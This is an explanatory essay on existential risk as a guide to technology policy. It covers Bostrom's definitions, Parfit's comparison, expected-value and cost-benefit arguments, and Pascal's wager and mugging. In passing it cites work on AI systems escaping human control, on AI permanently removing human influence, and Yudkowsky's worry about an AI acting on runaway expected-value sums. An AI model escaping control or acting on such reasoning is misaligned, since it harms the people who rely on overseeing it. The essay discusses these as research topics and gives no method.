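# Is existential risk a useful concept for guiding technology policy?

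## What is an existential risk, and what is in dispute?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Many lists also include asteroid impacts, though near the bottom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this sense in *Existential Risks* (2002), and writers on technology and government have since adopted it. Many of them want to use it to set priorities. A government has limited money and attention, so if only a few dangers threaten the entire human future, it may have reason to put those ahead of almost everything else. Some philosophers believe it does, even when the chance of averting the disaster is very small. Critics think this reasoning is mistaken, but they disagree about which step is wrong.

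### The definition and its four classes

Bostrom arrived at the idea by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. Personal risks include car theft, which is endurable, and a fatal car crash, which is "terminal". Local risks include a recession in one country, which is endurable, and genocide, which is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is a global risk, but humanity can survive it. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the event that occurs when such a risk comes true. Bostrom also counts a lifetime prison sentence as terminal, because it permanently rules out the life the prisoner hoped to lead. The second half of the definition applies the same idea to the species.

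Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made two small changes to the wording. Extinction now had to be "premature". Humanity will end eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and Bostrom would count it as an existential success if it had realized much of its potential by then. The definition also now referred to the potential for "desirable" development, which introduces a value judgment. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, so descendants who had evolved beyond *Homo sapiens* would still be included, and their arrival need not be a disaster.

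The 2013 paper divides existential risks into four classes. All four refer to "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. A terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills everyone.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. After an all-out nuclear war the survivors might live at subsistence level, and advanced civilization might never return.
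- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the value it could have had, and nobody can put the matter right. In Bostrom's example machines replace people, but the machines have no conscious experience, so that there is great wealth and nobody to enjoy it.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity in good order and something later wrecks its prospects, such as an attack by a hostile alien civilization. Bostrom lists this class for completeness, since people alive now can do little about it beyond getting the earlier stages right.

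Bostrom regards extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive categories and admits that flawed realization and subsequent ruination depend on values. But values also determine which categories belong on the list. If humanity lived in comfort for a million years at roughly its present technical level and then died out, that would be permanent stagnation and hence an existential catastrophe, though many people would consider it a fairly good outcome. Bostrom counts it because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, so failing to reach it is on the face of it an enormous loss. Someone who does not value the future in that way will find the classification odd. Bostrom's definition partly accommodates this view, because it allows that an existential catastrophe need not be bad, all things considered.

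"Potential" is also hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines a totalitarian world government with about a 99 percent chance of lasting until humanity dies out. If humanity's potential is the best future still possible, the regime has not destroyed it, since people might still overthrow their rulers and flourish. Yet the takeover seems like the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value. On this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it makes a good future drastically less likely, even if that future remains possible.

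Global catastrophic risk is a looser term than existential risk, and means a risk of severe harm on a global scale from which humanity may recover. Bostrom's examples of global but endurable disasters include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. The distinction depends on whether humanity can recover, and the number of deaths matters only insofar as it affects recovery. An existential catastrophe also need not be an obvious global catastrophe at the time. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a lasting dystopia could arrive with little bloodshed or economic damage.

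### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for separating unrecoverable catastrophes from recoverable ones comes from the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. He thought the difference between that war and extinction was "very much greater".

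His reason was how long the future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were compressed into a day, civilization so far would take up a fraction of a second. A war that killed 99 percent of today's eight billion people would leave 80 million who might rebuild, while a war that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing.

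The comparison depends on how many future lives the 99 percent war would prevent. Let *N* be the number of people now alive, *F* the number who would live later if peace held, and *r* the share of those later people who would never live because of the war. If every life counts equally, the loss in going from peace to the 99 percent war is 0.99*N* + *rF* lives, and the further loss in going from that war to extinction is 0.01*N* + (1 − *r*)*F*. The second loss is larger whenever (1 − 2*r*)*F* is greater than 0.98*N*. If the survivors rebuild within a few thousand years and human history then runs for millions more, *r* is close to zero, *F* is far larger than *N*, and the second loss is much larger, as Parfit claimed. If they never rebuild, *r* may approach 1, making the first loss larger. Nearly all the loss then comes from the 99 percent war, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

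The sum also gives people who do not yet exist the same weight as people who do, and it treats their lives as worth having. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Greaves notes that the badness of extinction is much less clear on "person-affecting" views. These views judge an outcome by its effects on particular people, and it is uncertain whether anyone loses by never being born. People who care far more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness may also doubt that extinction would be bad. Some hold that humans harm other animals so much that an early end to humanity would be a net gain. Parfit's comparison is more persuasive to people who already think that more good lives make a better world.

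### Expected value and the chance of making a difference

Defenders of Parfit's thought turn it into advice by using expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a dam has a 1 percent chance of failing in the next ten years, and its failure would drown 50,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 50,000, or 500. The actual number will be either zero or 50,000, but the expected number lets us compare this danger with others.

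Suppose the local council can afford only one of two projects. Strengthening the dam would cut the chance of failure from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and improving the roads would save 150 lives for certain. The dam work would save 200 lives in expectation (0.004 × 50,000), so a council that maximizes expected value will choose it, even though the work has only a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a failure.

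In this example, the 1 percent is the baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens if the decision-maker does nothing more about it. The 0.4 percent is the probability of making a difference, the amount by which the action changes the probability of catastrophe. If the baseline risk is *p*, the action lowers it by *d*, and the loss at stake is *V*, then the expected loss without action is *pV*, but the action is worth only *dV*. An action can't remove more risk than the baseline, but the baseline is otherwise a poor guide to how much it can remove, since there may be no known way to reduce a large danger and a cheap precaution may eliminate a small one.

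The physicist Adrian Kent applied this kind of calculation to a real case in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). Some people had feared that a new particle collider in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, might destroy the Earth, and physicists had published upper bounds on the danger. One bound was about one chance in fifty million over ten years. Multiplied by a world population of six billion, that allows up to 120 expected deaths, before counting any future generations. Kent argued that nobody would call an experiment negligibly dangerous if it were likely to kill even one person, so a bound that sounds reassuring may not be. The collider is also an unusually simple case because whoever could cancel the experiment could remove all of its risk, whereas no single government can do the same for nuclear war. For the collider, the baseline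 risk and the probability of making a difference were therefore the same number.

For existential risk in general, the baseline risk and the amount by which an action reduces it may differ greatly. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent. In 2013 he reported that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for this century were fairly typical, but warned that they relied heavily on subjective judgment. His best-known calculation, however, concerns reductions in risk as small as a millionth of one percentage point. A critic who objects to "tiny probabilities" may mean either the baseline risk or the reduction, so it helps to ask which.

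Bostrom uses "probability" to mean roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence available at the time. In his view, the first atomic test in 1945 carried an existential risk because some of those involved feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. A risk in this sense can shrink or grow through research alone.

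### Three disputes

In a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the sociologist Steve Fuller argued that existential risk is not the "high concept" people take it for, meaning a single idea that can organize a whole field. Within a few sentences he also called the events in question very unlikely and compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it prudent to believe in God, however much one doubts that he exists. A person can accept any one of these three objections without accepting the others.

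The comparison with Pascal raises the question in decision theory of whether vast stakes should be allowed to outweigh tiny probabilities, which data on viruses or asteroids can't settle. Christian Tarsney (2023) examined the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. He found it robust for anyone who simply maximizes expected value and does not mind relying on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs". Many people do mind, and Petra Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, begins from the sense that something is wrong with a theory that makes what we should do depend on such probabilities.

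Whether the probabilities are tiny is a separate, largely empirical question. Suppose that a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe this century from 10 percent to 9 percent. The treaty then has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is better than the council's 1 in 250 chance with its dam, and defending it requires no unusual theory of rational choice. Suppose instead that one donor's gift lowers the risk by one part in ten billion. The case for the gift then depends on how that tiny chance weighs against the size of the loss, and the Pascalian worry applies in full. The same danger can produce both situations, depending on who is acting and what they can do.

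Even if everyone agreed on the odds and how to weigh them, they could still disagree about whether the category of existential risk helps policymakers. Officials write rules for pathogens, warheads and computer systems, each with its own science and law, and grouping them under one heading may not have an obvious benefit. The category might provide a useful threshold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper on preparing for AI systems that escape human control, uses existential catastrophe as a "natural boundary" between permanent disasters and those that are ultimately reversible. But permanence is hard to observe. Someone who lived through the totalitarian takeover that Greaves describes could not know for certain whether it would last.

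Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a different objection in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable, and they would rather study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of either. Some recent work on AI keeps the term but divides it into distinct outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) retains a definition close to Bostrom's, but splits existential catastrophe into extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human influence. It requires anyone who proposes a path to disaster to specify which of these outcomes it leads to. That may be the more useful part for a regulator, since a measure that keeps some people alive through a collapse could do nothing to keep them in control of their own affairs.

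## Why do some give existential risk priority?

People prioritize existential risk for different reasons. Some point to the number of people who could live in the future. Others value humanity as a shared project, or think it unwise to close off choices before we know which are worth making. A few set aside the far future and argue from what governments already spend to keep their citizens alive. These arguments would justify very different amounts of sacrifice, and a critic can refute one without refuting the others.

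### Counting future lives

Bostrom begins his 2013 calculation by assuming, as Parfit's comparison requires, that future lives are worth having and count as much as present ones. He also assumes that the value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He does not defend these assumptions, but anyone who grants them can measure the loss from an existential catastrophe by counting the good lives it would prevent.

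He first counts only biological humans on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it could support 10¹⁶ (10 quadrillion) lives of about a hundred years each. An action that lowers the probability of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. A reduction ten times as large would be worth as much as saving a billion people for certain.

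Bostrom then considers a future in which most minds run on computers. He supposes that a star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so one star could support 10²⁵ minds at once. Adding up the stars within reach, he arrives at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He allows this figure only a 1 percent chance of being correct, and asks what it would be worth to cut the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The multiplication is:

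10⁵² lives × 10⁻² (chance that the figure is correct) × 10⁻²⁰ (cut in risk) = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom, however, gives the answer as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Readers found the same discrepancy in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. One wondered whether Bostrom had meant the old British billion, a million million. But then the inputs give 10²⁴ and the stated answer becomes 10²⁶, so the two still disagree.

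The slip doesn't weaken Bostrom's conclusion, since the correct answer favors it even more. Still, it is strange that a calculation can be off by a factor of ten billion without changing anyone's advice. If a council made a mistake that large about its dam, somebody would notice, because people have some idea how many live downstream. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes a critic who complained that such sums give a "false sense of statistical precision". The same critic repeated Bostrom's figure uncorrected and then paraphrased "a hundred billion times as much" as "100 billion more lives", which shrinks it again by a factor of about a billion.

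That complaint is only half right, since Bostrom offers orders of magnitude and says openly that several of his astronomical inputs are debatable. The greater weakness is that the number of future lives is large enough to settle any comparison with ordinary goods before anyone has estimated what a policy would do. Bostrom chose the figure of 10⁻²⁰ to show how small a reduction in risk would suffice, not to estimate a policy's effect. When a government chooses between two ways of reducing existential risk, the number of future lives is the same for both and cancels out. The choice then depends on how much each policy would lower the risk, which his calculation does not estimate.

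Bostrom says only that one "might" argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good, and he adds in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value in this way. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad argues that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated.

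### Maxipok

In 2002, Bostrom had already drawn a practical rule from the size of the stakes. He called it maxipok, and it is to make an "okay outcome" as likely as possible, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He described it as a rule of thumb "at best", because there are clearly moral aims besides preventing the end of the world. The 2013 version applies only when people act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, so it does not cover how parents treat their children. He meant it to help people set priorities, because altruism is scarce and he thought people wasted much of it on projects that mainly made them feel good.

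Suppose one program would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90 percent to 90.1 percent and do nothing else, while another would double the world's income without changing that chance. Maxipok favors the first because it ranks options only by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, regardless of how good the resulting future would be. This approximates ranking by expected value only if futures without catastrophe differ little in value compared with the gap between them and catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi have since disputed that assumption.

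Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Maximin ignores probabilities, and Bostrom thinks it gives absurd advice here. Nobody can remove existential risk entirely, since a remote cosmic accident might destroy the Earth at any moment. The worst possible outcome of every action therefore includes extinction, so under maximin we should do whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is coming, which Bostrom takes to mean that we should all start partying. Under maxipok, we should instead try to make extinction less likely.

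### Reasons that do not depend on counting

A person may reject all of this arithmetic and still think that the end of humanity would be uniquely bad. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who in 1989 proposed to base this part of ethics on a commitment to "the future of humanity as a vast project". The project includes the pursuit of a more just and peaceful society, the search for knowledge, the arts, the particular traditions that people belong to, and the hope that our grandchildren will be able to care about their own grandchildren. Adams compares it to a single life, whose shape matters to the person living it in a way that no isolated experience does. He thinks the shape of human history matters in a similar way, which a total or average of everyone's welfare doesn't capture.

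An existential catastrophe would end this project or cripple it, so Adams's view gives us a strong reason to prevent one. It is harder to say how strong, because we can't measure loyalty in units and multiply it by 10⁻⁸. Adams's view also seems to differ from Bostrom's on what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom would class a million years of comfortable life at today's technical level as permanent stagnation, but such a life might continue Adams's project quite well. A rich civilization of machines that had forgotten us would seem more like the end of that project.

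Bostrom adds that we may have a duty, as custodians, to pass on what our ancestors handed down to us. We would owe this duty at least partly to people who have already lived, so it avoids the question of whether anyone loses by never being born. He also mentions religious reasons (God might be displeased if we destroyed his creation) and the many preferences of living people that a catastrophe would frustrate. But he concedes that moral theories may differ substantially over how much priority existential risk deserves. He cites James Lenman, who has argued that it largely does not matter when humanity dies out, provided it does not happen too soon.

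Bostrom's more ambitious argument starts from moral uncertainty. We may be confused about what is valuable, and we may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, it is worth keeping our options open while we get better at choosing among them. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might pick a future that looked ideal but was badly flawed. They would do better to become wiser before choosing, and extinction would take away that chance.

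The argument for waiting works only if later people will choose better than we would. Someone who expects the future to hold mostly suffering can reply that extinction rules out the terrible options along with the good ones. Bostrom therefore aims for a humanity with great powers "and a propensity to use them wisely". He even suggests that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end itself, in the unlikely case that long deliberation recommends it. The argument is still a good one for people who are unsure, because extinction is irreversible and a free and thoughtful humanity could still choose it later. It gives much less support to survival under a regime that nobody can ever change.

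Giving existential risk priority does not mean halting technology. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. If the rocket burns just enough fuel to hover, it stays up longer but crashes when the fuel runs out. It should instead burn fuel faster to reach space, where it can coast for a very long time. The comparison works only if there is a safe state to reach, and Bostrom admits that nobody knows the best way to get there.

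### The cost-benefit case for people now alive

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on prevention than governments now undertake, even if future generations do not matter at all. Finance ministries do not consider the very distant future when they decide what to fund, and on this argument they would not need to in order to justify the extra spending.

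US agencies put a price on safety by studying how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, or how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value for preventing one death, which the department adjusts for inflation and income and which is now $14.2 million. If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, removing that risk is worth $1,420 to each of them, or $14.2 million for the one death it prevents on average.

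Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. They take their odds mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chances over the next hundred years at 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 percent, which comes to 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

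Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today. On the assumptions they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

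The sum is easy to repeat with the current official value. Take a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million Americans, and a policy that lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage point:

330 million people × $14.2 million × 0.001 ≈ $4.7 trillion

If only five in nine people would die, the figure is $2.6 trillion, or about $1.3 trillion after the same discounting. A $400 billion package would then pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,300. Using Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point in the calculation above gives a benefit of only about $47 million, or 3.3 lives, whereas he counted 100 million lives. The cost-benefit argument therefore supports only policies that reduce the risk appreciably. Because it doesn't rely on minute chances, the comparison with Pascal does not apply to it.

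The economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches much larger amounts in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones models a society that can spend money now to reduce a one-time risk of extinction from AI. In his baseline case, the risk is 1 percent, spending could remove at most half of it, and there are ten years in which to act. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. When Jones ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges and no weight on future generations, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the runs, though, it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Lowering the risk in the baseline case from 1 percent to 0.1 percent also reduces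 the best amount to zero.

Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14 percent of US GDP a year, so the two estimates differ greatly. They priced particular programs, while Jones assumed a relationship between spending and risk in which spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable danger. Nobody has measured that relationship, and there may be no useful way to spend trillions of dollars a year on AI safety. His result is better evidence of what safety would be worth than of how much spending would reduce the risk.

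Critics can also contest Shulman and Thornley's inputs. Their calculation treats Ord's 10 percent risk from AI as a risk of mass death, but his figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including a permanent loss of control in which most people survive. The assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage point is also a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures. Their case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't need extreme scenarios. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect those measures to cost.

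### The price of delay

A cost-benefit analysis also has to count the benefits people lose when a government holds a technology back. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people now alive should be willing to wait for AI that far surpasses human ability. About 170,000 people die every day, and such AI might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without it. If all goes well with it, they live an average of 1,400 more years, based on the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy becomes (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

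The 97 percent is a break-even point for life expectancy, far above any risk that people should accept. It depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even point would be 33 percent. Bostrom then includes progress in safety research, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and people's reluctance to gamble the years they already have. With these additions, some delay is often best, usually of months or a few years. The delay is longer if the initial danger is very high.

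In 2013, counting all future lives, Bostrom called a delay of several million years "brief". His views are consistent because he distinguishes the interests of existing people from an impersonal view that includes everyone who might ever live. But the two standards can lead a regulator to opposite decisions. Suppose a ten-year delay results in the loss of about 620 million lives, the number that would end in that time at the present death rate. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about six millionths of a percentage point. If only people now alive count, it has to cut the risk by at least several percentage points.

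In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader predicted that people would loosely quote it as making that argument. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, and meant it as one component of a more complex view. Jones reports a similar result from his own earlier work: if AI lowers mortality, people may have reason to accept fairly large risks to get it. Concern for people now alive therefore supports funding safety more clearly than it supports slowing technology down. Shulman and Thornley's package largely avoids this conflict because it funds protection and research without slowing AI.

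### How much more longtermism would ask

Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future lives "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for very small reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to leave fields that are only slightly dangerous, or build sealed colonies underground and train the residents to restart civilization. To fund this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. It would soon lose the support of most voters.

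They think it would also gain little by doing so, because the most promising measures against existential risk already pass the ordinary test and each new measure has less risk left to remove. In their hypothetical example, there is a 10 percent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, adding the other would remove only a quarter of a percentage point.

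For someone who cares mainly about people now alive, this is a good reason to stop when the costs exceed the benefits, but it should not satisfy anyone who accepts Bostrom's count. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the remaining quarter of a percentage point is worth 25 trillion lives, and calling it a small addition assumes the very point in dispute. Shulman and Thornley's better argument is political. A policy that most citizens accept can last, and longtermists who promise not to push governments beyond it give everyone else less reason to fear them.

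The two policies would still fund somewhat different things. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent. With a fixed budget, a longtermist government would probably move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. It would also build refuges, which would save few people now alive but might allow survivors to rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would pay for refuges with whatever citizens are willing to give for the sake of the future. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, which they think would pay for extensive refuges.

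People who give existential risk priority find some encouragement in a survey that bears on Parfit's comparison. Only 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Answering a survey costs nothing, though, and it is less clear how many respondents would pay every year for a safeguard, such as a bunker, that they will probably never use.

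## Is the argument a version of Pascal's wager?

Bostrom's multiplication of 10⁵² lives by a reduction in risk too small to notice reminds many readers of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that a sensible gambler would bet on God. Fuller draws the comparison in his IEET essay, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have applied it to AI. Critics usually mean it as a refutation, but philosophers have found several separate faults in Pascal's argument, and some of them do not apply to the argument about extinction.

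### Pascal's bet

Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and that everyone still has to live either as if God exists or as if he doesn't. He therefore treated belief as a bet. The table below follows the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*. *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ stand for finite amounts of good or bad, whose exact size doesn't matter.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
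|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Bet against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

If *p* is the probability that God exists, the expected value of betting on God is ∞ × *p* + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*), which is infinite for any *p* above zero. The expected value of betting against God is *f*₂ × *p* + *f*₃ × (1 − *p*), which is finite. Betting on God therefore has the higher expected value whether *p* is one in two or one in a trillion.

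The best-known objection is that the table leaves out other possible gods. Pascal had the Catholic God in mind, but Denis Diderot pointed out in 1746 that an imam could reason in the same way. The philosopher J. L. Mackie later added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and of Odin. If several gods each offer an infinite reward to their own followers, betting on any of them has infinite expected value, so expected value no longer favors one religion over another. Some defenders of Pascal break the tie by choosing the most probable god. This is sensible, but it requires weighing the evidence for each religion, which Pascal had hoped to avoid.

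Other objections concern the infinity. Some philosophers doubt that infinite value makes sense. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek accept it for the sake of argument and show that Pascal's rule then provides no reason to choose one option over another, because every option has infinite expected value. Suppose you toss a coin and bet on God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss is worth as much as outright belief. The same is true if you plan to bet on God only if your lottery ticket wins. Even going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value, provided there is some chance that you will end up a believer anyway.

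A strict atheist can also reject the wager by setting *p* at zero, but nobody can do that for nuclear war, because the warheads exist. The objections to infinity do not apply to Bostrom's calculation, since 10¹⁶ lives and 10⁵² lives are both finite. Any fault his reasoning shares with Pascal's must therefore be one that does not depend on infinite stakes.

### The mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described such a case. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, in which 3↑↑3 is 3 raised to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger still.

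Yudkowsky's difficulty is that the stranger's claim is hard to believe, but not improbable enough to offset the number of victims. On one standard way of making Occam's razor precise, a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer. Adding an arrow lengthens the program only slightly, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor while raising the number of victims by a vastly larger one. Anyone who multiplies the probability by the number of victims will therefore pay the stranger. Yudkowsky would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he had no solution. He worried about an AI that would do the multiplication and act on the answer.

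The objection that other gods might exist does not work here. Infinite rewards are all the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel, but opposing possibilities with finite stakes cancel only if they are exactly equal. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the stranger might just as easily kill everyone because you had paid. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If that is even slightly true of this stranger, the difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still overwhelming.

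*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with ten times its contents, or 100 livres. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal sensibly replies that he thinks the man is much less likely to produce the larger sum.

 

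That defence works for money because large sums are harder to find than small ones. The mugger gets around it by claiming magical powers that make large promises no harder to keep than small ones. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, and he values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which are worth 100 in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected gain of 99 happy days. When Pascal worries that infinities may have confused him, the mugger assures him that the powers are "strictly finite".

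### Ten lives for a pint

Neither mugger has much in common with a civil servant who wants money for vaccines. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, offers a closer comparison by removing the magic and taking the stakes from the literature on existential risk. In a pub, a mugger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says that the pub's brewery also develops vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys him a pint, he says, the brewery can finish the vaccine in time.

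Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. Supposing the plague is real, he gives the story about the brewery one in a million. The mugger has already shown him Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, and now multiplies the three numbers:

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity may die out later from some other cause. He puts the chance of that at 99 percent, which cuts the value of the pint to 0.1 lives. The mugger calls this two hundred days of life, but a tenth of a 20,000-day life is 2,000 days. At £2 for a tenth of a life, the price is £20 per life, and Pascal buys the drink.

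Pascal still has a reason to pay if he leaves out the 10¹⁶ future lives. Suppose he counts only the 330 million people now living in the United States, at the official value of $14.2 million each. A one in a quadrillion chance of saving them all is worth about $4.70, which is still more than the price of the pint. But the narrower count limits the stakes, so if Pascal becomes ten times more skeptical, the chance is worth only 47 cents and he can refuse. A mugger who quotes Bostrom's 10⁵² lives could face a credence of 10⁻⁵⁰ and still offer 100 lives in expectation.

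The weak point in the story is that its conclusion depends entirely on credences Pascal makes up at the bar. He has no evidence that would distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion. If he had said one in a trillion for both claims, the pint would have been worth a hundred-millionth of a life, before any allowance for later extinction.

Balfour extends the problem to people who never meet a mugger. Suppose Pascal can buy his groceries at either of two shops. The road to one passes a diplomatic building, so he is slightly more likely to crash into an envoy about to conclude a treaty against nuclear war. Pascal replies that he can invent a story about the other shop too. Its packaging is bright orange, which might make some future leader who shops there a little more impulsive, whereas the shop near the diplomats uses a calming light blue. He concludes that the risks roughly balance,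 so he may as well go to the better shop.

The mugger would object that a rough comparison of the shops isn't enough. If one shop raises the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁴ more than the other, the difference is worth 100 lives, which outweighs any saving on groceries. Pascal would have to judge everything he did, including disturbing dust, by its effect on the chance of extinction. He might even have to commit murder if the calculation favored it.

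This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to maximize expected value in every decision with no limit on the stakes. It is less serious for most policy. Part of Pascal's trouble is that he has no idea which shop is safer, whereas health officials who monitor wastewater for new pathogens have good reason to think that early warning makes an epidemic less likely to spread, even if they may be unsure how much good the monitoring will do.

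### Elections and engine failures

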